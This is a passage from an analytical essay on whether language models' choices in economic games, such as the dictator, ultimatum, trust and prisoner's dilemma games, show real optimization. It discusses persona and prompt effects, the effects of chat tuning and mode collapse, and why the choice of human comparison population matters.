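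Larger models have this problem too. Ye and colleagues told models to play as a strategic person who wants to maximize their own payoff, and wrote this persona as prose, a bullet list or a table. When both players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma were given the bullet list, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often than when both were given the prose. The format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

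GPT-5.2 also played against a scripted partner that always cooperated, and earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating earns 3 points against this partner and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose. The prose may have led the model to expect retaliation, but both versions stated the same goal, and a difference this large makes it hard to say how strongly the model pursues it.

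Changes to a prompt's content, by contrast, can give a model a good reason to play differently. A self-interested persona reduced the cooperation of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B from 100% to zero. This isn't a sign of weak optimization, since a strong optimizer should also change its choices when its instructions change its goal. Telling Qwen3 8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. That change is harder to justify, though it is consistent with the lower cooperation of some reasoning models.

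### Selfish and unselfish personas in the trust game

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared persona effects with actual differences between people. The study used the public web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could give 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled as usual, and the receiver could return any part of their total.

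The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment. Ou and colleagues classed women who gave less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game as selfish, and those who gave 15 or more as unselfish. Each group made up about 30% of the women. The table shows the shares that players sent and returned in the one-shot game. A few of the figures are calculated from the percentage gaps between models and people that the paper reports.

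| | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the experiment | 49% | 66% | 18% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 37% |

Without a persona, all three models sent about half, as people did, and returned 23% to 32%, compared with 17% for people. Changing the one-word persona in the prompt had 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect as switching to another company's model, so how a model compares with people in this game depends heavily on the prompt.

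Among the human players, selfish and unselfish women returned nearly the same share, but the models returned 20 to 43 percentage points more with an unselfish persona than with a selfish one.

But the selfish personas did not make the models maximize their own payoff. The models played against themselves, and a selfish Claude still sent 20% of its points and lost everything it sent, because as receiver it returned nothing. This could be weak optimization, or Claude may have taken "selfish" to mean stingy, which would still allow sending a little. The answers were also not independent, because each reply covered 30 one-shot games and the personas came after games without a persona in the same conversation.

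### Whether models repeat published results

A model can look human, or rational, because it is reproducing the experiment's usual results from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a study in which groups of models playing a naming game settled on a shared name. They asked 14 models whether the game's instructions reflected a known theory. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure would remain recognizable. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have no human results to compare with.

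Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognizing a game doesn't prove that a model takes its choices from memory. They added that the players could not have learned from any publication which of several equivalent names to choose. But they conceded that the objection may well apply to the ultimatum game. In informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices in that game to the existing literature. Such statements are weak evidence of what produced a choice. In SILICA, whether a model could name the game did not predict how it played.

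The naming game in SILICA shows that it is also easy to wrongly suspect models of relying on memory. In five models, the players agreed on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions, which looked like a convention they already had. When each player saw the names in a different order, the same models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a stable convention, instead of 50. They still settled on the same name as each other, so they shared a preference for certain names, but showing every player the same order had hidden a period of real adjustment.

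Teo has proposed testing models on new games whose solutions cannot be in their training data. Altering the payoffs of a known game is simpler. The model can still recognize the game, but the published result is no longer the best choice.

### When rejecting an offer pays 40 points

Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. A responder who cares only about points should reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above 40. At 40, both choices give the same number of points.

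People in the usual game often reject offers below about 30% and accept higher ones. A model that repeated this pattern would reject 10 or 20 points in the altered game, just as a maximizer would. Their responses would differ only for offers between about 30 and 40. When the models made their own offers, seven of nine never received one in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50, many times in both versions of the game.

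Only R1-Distill used the threshold that maximizes its payoff. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting.

This table shows what these strategies would earn on average over the nine offers if a player followed them without error:

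| Strategy in the altered game | Average points |
|---|---|
| Reject everything below 40 (R1-Distill) | 41.7 |
| Reject up to 30, accept from 33 (Qwen3 32B) | 40.6 |
| Reject everything | 40.0 |
| Accept everything (Qwen3 8B) | 32.2 |

In the altered game, rejecting every offer earns almost as much as playing perfectly. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 7B rejected nearly every offer even in the usual game, where rejecting always means fewer points, so a high rejection rate in the altered game would not be evidence that they understood it. Average earnings and rejection rates are therefore much less informative here than the exact offers at which a model changes its answer.

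Among the other models, Qwen3 14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, while Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B rejected fewer offers when rejecting paid more. Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.1 8B rejected offers too unsystematically to have a threshold. Qwen2.5 7B's threshold rose from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf counts as only a partial adjustment. That seems too harsh if the model rejected everything up to 40 and accepted the rest, because the model loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40.

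A model's percentile among human players in the usual game could not have separated these explanations, because a responder who wants only points and a model that repeats the textbook solution both accept every offer. When rejecting an offer earns the responder 40 points, a responder who wants only points rejects offers below 40, while a model that repeats the textbook solution still accepts them. Qwen3 8B's answers fit the textbook solution to the usual game, though they also fit a habit of saying yes. Telling the two responders apart in the altered game requires no human data, because the payoffs determine which offers earn more than rejection.

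Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3 32B's threshold of 30 as a human threshold that the model remembered. This is possible, but the model had no threshold in the usual game, where a remembered one would apply most directly. Another explanation is that the model gives a little weight to the proposer's payoff. Suppose that the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, and that the responder's own payoff has a weight b of 0.89 in the linear formula. Rejecting, which pays the responder 40, then has a utility of 0.89 × 40 = 35.6. Accepting 30 has a utility of 0.89 × 30 + 0.11 × 70 = 34.4, so the responder rejects it, but accepting 33 has a utility of 36.7, so the responder accepts. The same responder would accept every offer in the usual game. By this formula, R1-Distill's rejection of 37 implies a weight above 0.95. Changing the rejection payment to 20 or 60 would help decide between the explanations,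 because a remembered threshold would stay near 30, while a threshold produced by a fixed weight would move with the payment.

R1-Distill's result is the best evidence in SILICA that a model was pursuing a payoff, but it comes from only one model. R1-Distill completed just three baseline runs in each one-shot game and 11 in the prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the other eleven models in more than its reasoning. SILICA also doesn't show how frontier models would respond, since all twelve models had to fit on one graphics card. One author designed and analyzed the tests, though the code, transcripts and results are public.

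Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more in every round. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, even though defecting lost it points. Three of the ten models with enough data showed this last-round defection. This somewhat weakens the last-round test, because a model could have learned from published experiments that players defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the last round of Affonso's games looked like the pursuit of points, but it could also come from such learning. It was far more consistent than Qwen's, and running Affonso's games with payoffs that favor cooperation would show whether Gemini's switch depends on the incentive.

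## What chat tuning does to the match with human choices

A habit such as always giving half could come from the text a base model learned to predict, or from the chat tuning that followed. Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version shows what the tuning changed. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 such pairs of open models, with 135 million to 72 billion parameters, to see which version better predicted people's choices in economic games.

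### Predicting people instead of playing

The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of games with several rounds:

- **Bargaining (1,788 decisions).** Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects.
- **Persuasion (3,180).** A seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message, and the person decides whether to buy. This repeats for 20 rounds.
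- **Negotiation (1,182).** A buyer and a seller alternate price proposals. The person can accept, reject or trade with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games (3,900).** People played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and of the battle of the sexes, in which both players gain by coordinating but prefer different options.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model a prompt containing the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The prompt ended just before the word for the decision, and they read off the model's probabilities for that word. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 60%, "reject" 30% and all other words 10%, its predicted chance of acceptance would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. This method also works for base models, which might otherwise continue the text with something other than a decision.

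Predicting people's choices differs from playing the game because a player has to pick one option. If 60% of people accept an offer, the best prediction is 60%, whatever the model would do in their place. A model could play the equilibrium and still predict people badly, because people often don't play it.

The score was the correlation between the predicted probabilities and the actual decisions, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions, so a model that overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points in every situation would not score any lower. The results show which model better predicts when people accept, but not whether its choices have the same distribution as theirs.

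### Long games, single decisions and lotteries

Each comparison in this table pits a base model against its chat-tuned version on one kind of task:

| | Base model predicted better | Chat-tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

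Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the long games. This count leaves out pairs where either model often put its probability on words other than the decision, or where neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 of 480, a smaller but still clear lead. Many of the 120 pairs are closely related, including 32 from the Qwen family, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

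Even the better models did not predict people's decisions very well. Outside the matrix games, none reached a correlation of 0.5, which would account for a quarter of the variation in those decisions.

Part of the base models' lead over chat-tuned models in matching human choices came from the prompt format. In the main comparison, base models were given plain text, while chat-tuned models were given the same content with markers separating the user's message from the reply. Base models won by 9.7 to 1 in that setup, but by 5.0 to 1 when both were given plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both were given the chat format.

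The wording of the prompt mattered less. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One wording was an instruction to predict a participant's decision, and base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with it. This makes it unlikely that chat-tuned models lost only because they took the prompt as a request for their own choice.

The one-shot games and lotteries gave the opposite result. Many people had faced each problem, so the models predicted the share who chose each option. Chat-tuned models won about 4 to 1 across 2,416 games and 2.2 to 1 across 1,001 pairs of lotteries.

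Chat-tuned models also led in the first round of the long games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining lead is large enough to rule out chance. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. Chat-tuned models therefore seem to go wrong mainly in predicting how people react to what happened in earlier rounds.

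Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to a normative bias. Chat tuning rewards answers that raters approve of, so it moves a model toward behavior people endorse and away from things they do but do not endorse, such as bluffing and retaliation. In simple one-shot decisions, people act more in line with what they endorse, so the bias improves the match with their choices.

This account is plausible for the long games but less convincing for the one-shot ones. The paper uses "normative" both for choices people approve of and for game-theoretic solutions, and these can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the game-theoretic solution is to defect, while raters who reward fairness would presumably prefer cooperation. Yet chat-tuned models also won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot dilemmas. Chat tuning may simply have made them better at reading payoffs from a prompt or at recalling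 textbook results.

### What people approve of

If chat tuning teaches a model what people approve of, we need to know which choices people approve of in these games. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate all 11 ways a dictator could divide £10 in whole pounds. Participants could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their private opinion.

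Average approval was highest for the even split, whether a person decided or a language model decided on a person's behalf. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits, including the even one, as less appropriate when the model made them.

People approve of an even split in this game, but about twice as many of Engel's dictators gave nothing as gave half. A model that had learned only how people behave would give a wide range of amounts, while one that had learned only what they approve of would give half nearly every time, as GPT-4 did.

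In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated the rejection of offers in the ultimatum game but not the offers themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish which offer people approve of most. Niszczota and Antoniou also cite earlier research that found no clear norm for how a responder should behave. GPT-4's choices in 2023 fit this fairly well. Changes to the prompt easily shifted the lowest offer it would accept but never affected how much it gave as dictator.

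This is only indirect evidence about training, because the participants were not the raters whose judgments shaped any of these models. Approval also can't fully explain how newer models behave, since many of the chat-tuned models in Affonso's study cooperated less than people do.

### How preference training narrows a model's answers

Approval would not by itself make a model give half every time. Even if most raters prefer an even split, some probably prefer another amount, and one might expect a model to reflect this. The usual method of preference training exaggerates the majority's view instead:

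1. Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. The more often raters prefer one answer to another, the larger the difference between their scores.
3. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If training fully succeeds, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

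π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β means a weak penalty, so small differences in score become large differences in probability.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that when raters choose between two answers, this makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model considers equally likely. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

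A weaker preference is enough to produce a narrow cluster in the dictator game. Suppose a base model gives nothing 36% of the time and half 17% of the time, as people do, and 60% of raters prefer giving half to giving nothing. The odds of giving half instead of nothing start at 17/36, or 0.47. At β = 0.1, training multiplies them by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, which raises them to about 27 to 1. Of the times the trained model gives either half or nothing, it gives half about 96% of the time. Someone who saw only these choices might infer a strong preference for equality, although 40% of raters preferred giving nothing.

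GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same formula, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that narrow answers are the expected result of the training objective when the penalty is weak, rather than a malfunction. If two answers score equally, however, training keeps their relative odds from the starting model, so some of a chat-tuned model's habits may predate its tuning.

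The raters themselves may favor a conventional answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer familiar text, and an even split is a familiar way to share money.

Shapira and colleagues also use the formula to explain their results, but narrowing alone doesn't account for all of them. Under the formula, when there are two options, tuning adds (r(accept) − r(reject))/β to the log odds of accepting. If this amount were the same in every situation, tuning could change how often the model accepts, but not which situations it is more likely to accept in. But in bargaining, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for the chat-tuned version, so the tuning must have changed which situations led the model to accept.

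Training on example answers can also narrow a model's answers, sometimes more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through their training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version trained for reasoning, learning from example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference training removed another 4%. In the ordinary chat version, the losses were 38% and 23%. The tasks did not include economic games, but the result makes it risky to attribute every narrow distribution to raters' preferences. The more concentrated answers of newer GPT-4 checkpoints, for example, could have come from either stage.

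Tuning also does not always narrow a model's answers too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are too varied, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

### Repeating an answer without preferring it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time. When they asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time. But when they asked it to describe such distributions in a single answer, its descriptions were almost exactly right.

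GPT-4o presumably has no goal that 42 serves better than 41, so its consistency here is not a sign of strong optimization. The same tendency to repeat one answer could turn a slight preference for an even split into a $50 gift in every session. A model might also have learned quite accurately how much human gifts vary and still always give the same amount, because it makes only one choice per session.

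This tendency also grew with tuning. Jang and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from several target distributions, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For the open model OLMo 2, the distance was 0.24 before tuning, 0.32 after training on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. For Mistral 7B, which its developers say was tuned only on examples, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

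### Internal features behind generous choices

Looking inside a model can provide evidence that its choices alone cannot. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B playing the dictator game. They calculated its average gift from its next-word probabilities, much as Shapira and colleagues did for their predictions. The average was 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called the model a generous decision maker and 22.1% when it called the model a selfish one.

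To find out what produced this difference, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate signals, called features. They selected the 2,048 features whose activity best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. They sorted some of these features by whether they were more active in quick judgments, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, or in multi-step reasoning, such as solving math problems.

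The researchers then kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features they associated with multi-step reasoning reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the features associated with quick judgments reduced it by only 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of unsorted features reduced it by 0.6 points.

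Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences between the two prompts into a single adjustment and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. As an investor in the trust game, the model passed on 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% with the adjustment toward generosity, and 2.8% with the opposite one. The adjustment also moved choices in the expected direction in the ultimatum and public goods games, but hardly affected the answers to three short math puzzles.

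These effects are good evidence that the model's gifts depend on internal signals it also uses in other games, because a separate memorized answer for each game would not explain them. But the signals need not represent a goal of helping the recipient. Both the generous prompt and the adjustment moved gifts in the dictator game toward half, whereas a player who cared only about the recipient would give everything. The prompt and the adjustment may do little more than make the model follow the usual norm for sharing.

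The link to multi-step reasoning also doesn't show that the model weighed its options, because the researchers read each gift from the next-word probabilities, before the model could write out any reasoning. They studied only the chat-tuned version, so the experiment can't show whether tuning created these features or the base model already had them.

### Training as an optimization process

Chat tuning could therefore make a model's answers cluster tightly at an even split without the model searching for the best option when it chooses. Training would only have to make "50" the most likely continuation of a prompt about dividing $100. The model would not need to compare $50 with $40 or represent equality as a goal.

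One reply is that training is also an optimization process. It makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so an even split that results from it is still a product of optimization. That seems right, and the amount of selection can be measured in bits, as in the dictator game. If a base model gave half 17% of the time and its chat-tuned version always did, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the tuned version from the base model would be log2(1/0.17), or 2.56 bits. An even split gets the same score when choices are ranked by equality and human choices are the reference distribution.

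The two numbers agree only because this base model and people give half equally often. If the base model gave half 60% of the time, tuning would account for 0.74 bits, while the tuned model would still score 2.56 bits against people. Measuring how much training optimized the model therefore requires the base model's choices, which developers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not usually make available.

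Training also selects for high scores from a reward model, or for similarity to example answers, and the equality a model appears to pursue in the game matters only as far as it affects these. A model that gives half because such answers did well in training might keep doing so even when the recipient starts with some money and so ends up with more. But training can also produce a model that compares its options, as R1-Distill's answers in the altered ultimatum game suggest.

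Another way to test for such flexibility is to give a model a different goal in the prompt, but heavy tuning can interfere with the test. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom over loyalty to the group. With more training, the models took that side more often by default and became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instructed view. Training them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and largely preserved their default. If a chat-tuned model keeps giving half after an instruction to maximize its own money, it may therefore be failing to identify which choice the instruction calls for, rather than pursuing a fixed goal of equality.

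## Whether the human distribution can serve as the yardstick

The altered ultimatum game shows which responders are leaving points on the table without any human data. In most of the other games, a choice gets its rank only from the comparison with people. For that rank to measure optimization, six conditions have to hold:

- Researchers know the ordering without looking at the choice they want to score. Bomb risk and the 11–20 game come close, because the prize suggests what players want. Nothing in the rules of the dictator game says whether a dictator should care about money or equality.
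- Few people are already at the top. In the dictator game 36% of people keep everything, and 55% of the MobLab students defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, so the most selfish choice is ordinary in both games.
- The human data and the model data count the same thing. They rarely do, because most human data contain one choice each from many people, while the model data contain many choices from one model.
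- The stakes are comparable. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, report that even stakes of three months' income barely change how people play the ultimatum game, so the size of the sum may not matter much. But nobody can pay a model. Wang and colleagues wrote versions of a budget task with stakes 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large, which for a model changes only the digits in the prompt.
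- There is a good reason for comparing the model with these people rather than others. Most studies use students because their data are available.
- The result survives rewording. GPT-4's even split as dictator did, but GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less when its persona came as a bullet list instead of prose.

None of the games so far meets all six conditions. The first two depend on the game, so a better game could meet them. The choice of population and the mismatch between one model and many people affect the comparison in every game.

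### Which people to compare with

Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Orma herders in Kenya. The stakes were worth at least a day's local wage. Average offers ranged from about 25% to 57% of the sum, whereas averages for students in industrialized countries are mostly between 40% and 50%.

The lowest offers came from the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga, who farm and hunt in the Peruvian Amazon. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich (2000) compared the Machiguenga with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. The instructions were nearly identical, and both groups played for about 2.3 days' pay, which was $160 for the students. The Machiguenga offered an average of 26% of the stake, and the students offered 48%.

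Suppose a model offers its partner 30%, and we rank offers by how much the partner receives. More than 75% of the Machiguenga offered less than that, so the model scores over 2 bits against them. The Los Angeles offers had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so at most one of the 15 students could have offered 30% or less. The same offer scores at most 0.1 bits against those students.

Public goods games show an even larger effect. The table gives the score for contributing everything, ranked by what the other players receive:

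| | Average contribution | Contributed everything | Score for contributing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 22% | 0% | no finite score |
| University of Michigan students | 43% | 26% | 1.9 bits |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 54% | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| Orma | 58% | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 65% | 3.1% | 5.0 bits |

The Aché contributed more than the students on average, but a full contribution scores 3 bits higher against the Aché distribution than against the students', because the students mostly gave all or nothing while the Aché gave amounts in between. Some of the differences may come from the format, since the Machiguenga and the Michigan students withdrew money from a common pool and the others paid into one. Some samples are also tiny (21 Machiguenga and 24 Orma).

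In the ultimatum game, the population can change the ordering of offers as well as the tail share. Machiguenga responders rejected only 1 of 10 offers of 20% or less, so a proposer with $100 who offered them $15 would earn about $76 on average. The Hadza rejected 9 of 21 such offers, so offering them $20 would earn about $46 on average, less than the $50 from an accepted even split. A proposer who wants only money should therefore offer very little to the Machiguenga but might do better with a generous offer to the Hadza.

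Matching the human sample to a model's users by age or sex would not solve this. Henrich and colleagues found that individual traits did not consistently explain behavior in the games, while a society's involvement in markets and dependence on cooperation explained a substantial part of the variation between groups.

The right population depends on what the comparison is for. If a company wants to know how its customers would fare with a model negotiating for them, it should compare the model with those customers. That comparison shows what the customers gain or lose, not how strongly the model optimizes. For measuring optimization in general, no population seems to be a better baseline than the others, so anyone reporting a score in bits should at least name the group used.

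Human choices also depend on the options available. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) discusses an experiment in which dictators could also take money from the other player. On average, they took more than they gave. Keeping the whole sum is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but in this version it was fairly considerate.

Researchers have run these games in few societies, so some have tried simulating people from the others. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) compiled cultural profiles of six small-scale societies from web pages and gave them to GPT-3.5. They asked each simulated person about each of 11 possible splits 100 times, and concluded that the answers qualitatively resembled those of real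 people.

The simulations match human play less well in the details. In the ultimatum game, the most common offer was 60% in most of the simulated groups, but it ranged from 15% to 50% across Henrich and colleagues' societies. The simulated responders also rejected more offers than real ones do. In the dictator game, half is the most common gift among real Tsimane, but the simulated Tsimane agreed to an even split in only 3 of 100 trials and turned down nearly every other split as well. A real dictator has to choose some division, so these refusals don't provide a distribution in which to rank a gift.

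Part of the human benchmark also looks wrong. The paper lists 30% as the most common ultimatum offer among the Orma, but 54% of the Orma proposers in Henrich and colleagues' data offered half. Even with better simulations, scoring a model against simulated people would partly mean comparing one language model with another.

### Why thirty even splits are not thirty feats

GPT-4 made 30 even splits as dictator. Each scores 2.56 bits when measured by equality, so together they would add up to 77 bits. Adding them is a mistake, as it was for the chatbots that always cooperated, because it treats repeated answers as independent.

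The same model answered the same prompt in all 30 separate sessions, so whatever made $50 likely in one session made it likely in the others. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Deep Blue has to search for good moves in every game, but its programmers only had to optimize it once. If training gave GPT-4 a tendency to answer $50, that also happened once, and the 30 sessions only give better evidence of it.

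The sum also does not reflect that individual people often repeat their choices. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested how consistent people are by having 176 economics students divide tokens with another person in 8 or 11 problems. The tokens were worth different amounts to the two players. Twenty-five students (14.2%) divided the tokens so that both players earned exactly the same amount in every problem.

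A model that did this in every problem would score 2.8 bits against these students, hardly more than a single even split scores against Engel's dictators. The score is this low because largely the same students equalize payoffs each time. If the eight problems were independent events, each with a 17% chance, the same record would score 20.4 bits. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

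Andreoni and Miller also created 50,000 artificial students by drawing each decision at random from those that the real students had made in the same problem. They checked for contradictory choices, such as preferring A to B in one problem and B to A in another. In the eight-problem version, 76% of the artificial students contradicted themselves at least once, compared with 10% of the real ones (18 of 176). Combining single choices from many people therefore loses much of the consistency that individuals show.

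Better data would come from people who each played the same dictator game in 30 separate sessions. Researchers could then count players instead of answers, with GPT-4 as one player. If 10% of people gave half every time, GPT-4's record would score 3.3 bits, and if only 1% did, 6.6 bits. The comparison would still be imperfect because people remember earlier sessions, though mixing in other tasks or leaving weeks between sessions would help.

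People who share a norm will make similar choices even if none of them is trying very hard to achieve anything, so an unusually narrow range of choices doesn't have to come from strong optimization. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, found that ultimatum offers varied much less in the United States than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points in Los Angeles and 18 among the Mapuche of Chile. They suggest that Americans agree more about the proper way to play.

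### What an even split predicts when giving gets cheaper

People who make the same offer can have different reasons for it. When Henrich asked proposers in Los Angeles why they had offered half, many said they wanted to be fair. Others thought most people would accept less but wanted to be sure of their own $80. The few Machiguenga who offered half also called it fair, and they were certain that other Machiguenga would have accepted less.

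Dictators don't have to fear rejection, but a model that always gives half could still be any of these:

- An equality maximizer compares the possible divisions and picks the one with the smallest gap between the two payoffs.
- A satisficer accepts any gap that is small enough, and may have settled on half because it was the first acceptable division it considered.
- A norm follower gives half because people approve of it. Niszczota and Antoniou describe this with a utility function in which giving less than the norm has a psychological cost. The cost grows with the shortfall and with the player's inclination to follow rules.
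- A model with a remembered answer writes "half" because that is what texts about sharing money usually recommend or report.

In the dictator game, the textbook solution for a player who wants money is to give nothing. So even if models retrieve textbook solutions, as Teo argues, that would not explain an even split. Memory can explain one only if the model recalls something else, such as advice about fairness or the choices of real people.

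Models trained on descriptions of the same experiment can also play it differently. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), four models played a set of published dictator games 100 times each. The original study was almost certainly in their training data. Each model chose consistently, but Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned toward options with a larger total payoff.

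Andreoni and Miller's design can separate most of these explanations, because it changes the price of giving. Suppose the dictator has 60 tokens. In the cheap version, a token is worth 1 point if the dictator keeps it and 2 points if the dictator passes it on. In the expensive version, it is worth 2 points to the dictator and 1 to the recipient. The table shows how many tokens each kind of player would pass, along with the averages for Andreoni and Miller's students:

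| | Giving is cheap | Both values are 1 | Giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality maximizer | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Satisficer who accepts a gap of up to 20 points | 14 to 26 | 20 to 40 | 34 to 46 |
| Norm follower | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Remembered "half" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Maximizer of the combined payoff | 60 | any number | 0 |
| Students, on average | 19.4 | 14.6 | 12.7 |

An equality maximizer passes fewer tokens when a passed token is worth more relative to a kept one. Suppose a player divides 60 tokens. If each kept token is worth one point and each passed token is worth two, an equality maximizer passes 20 tokens, and both players get 40 points. If the values are swapped, it has to pass 40 tokens for both to get 40 points. A player who always passed 30 tokens would get 30 points and the recipient 60 in the first case, and 60 and 30 in the second.

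The norm follower in the table believes in giving half of the tokens and loses the equivalent of 1.5 points for every token below that. Keeping a token earns 1 point in the first two versions, too little to make up for breaking the norm. In the expensive version it earns 2 points, so this player keeps everything. With a stronger sense of duty, the norm follower would pass 30 tokens in that version too.

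The students' average moved in the opposite direction from the equality maximizer's choice, but it combines very different people. Of the students, 14.2% always equalized payoffs, 22.7% kept everything in every problem, and 6.2% gave the tokens to whoever gained most from them.

This test can't distinguish a satisficer who tolerates a gap of 30 points and considers half first from a model with a remembered answer, because both would pass 30 tokens in all three versions. A more extreme exchange rate would help to tell them apart. If each passed token were worth 4 points, giving half would leave the dictator with 30 points and the recipient with 120, a gap the satisficer would not tolerate. The norm might also require equal payoffs instead of equal numbers of tokens, in which case a norm follower would look like an equality maximizer until giving required too large a sacrifice.

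Teo proposes testing for memory by describing the same game in at least five different ways and checking whether the answer changes. A change would be evidence that the model is not a maximizer. A stable answer would be less informative, because a model could have learned a rule like "give half" well enough to apply it under any description.

Wang and colleagues' 25-round budget task already varied the price of giving for four models. The amounts the models gave at each price would help separate these explanations, which the consistency index can't do.

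### Where a human reference could work

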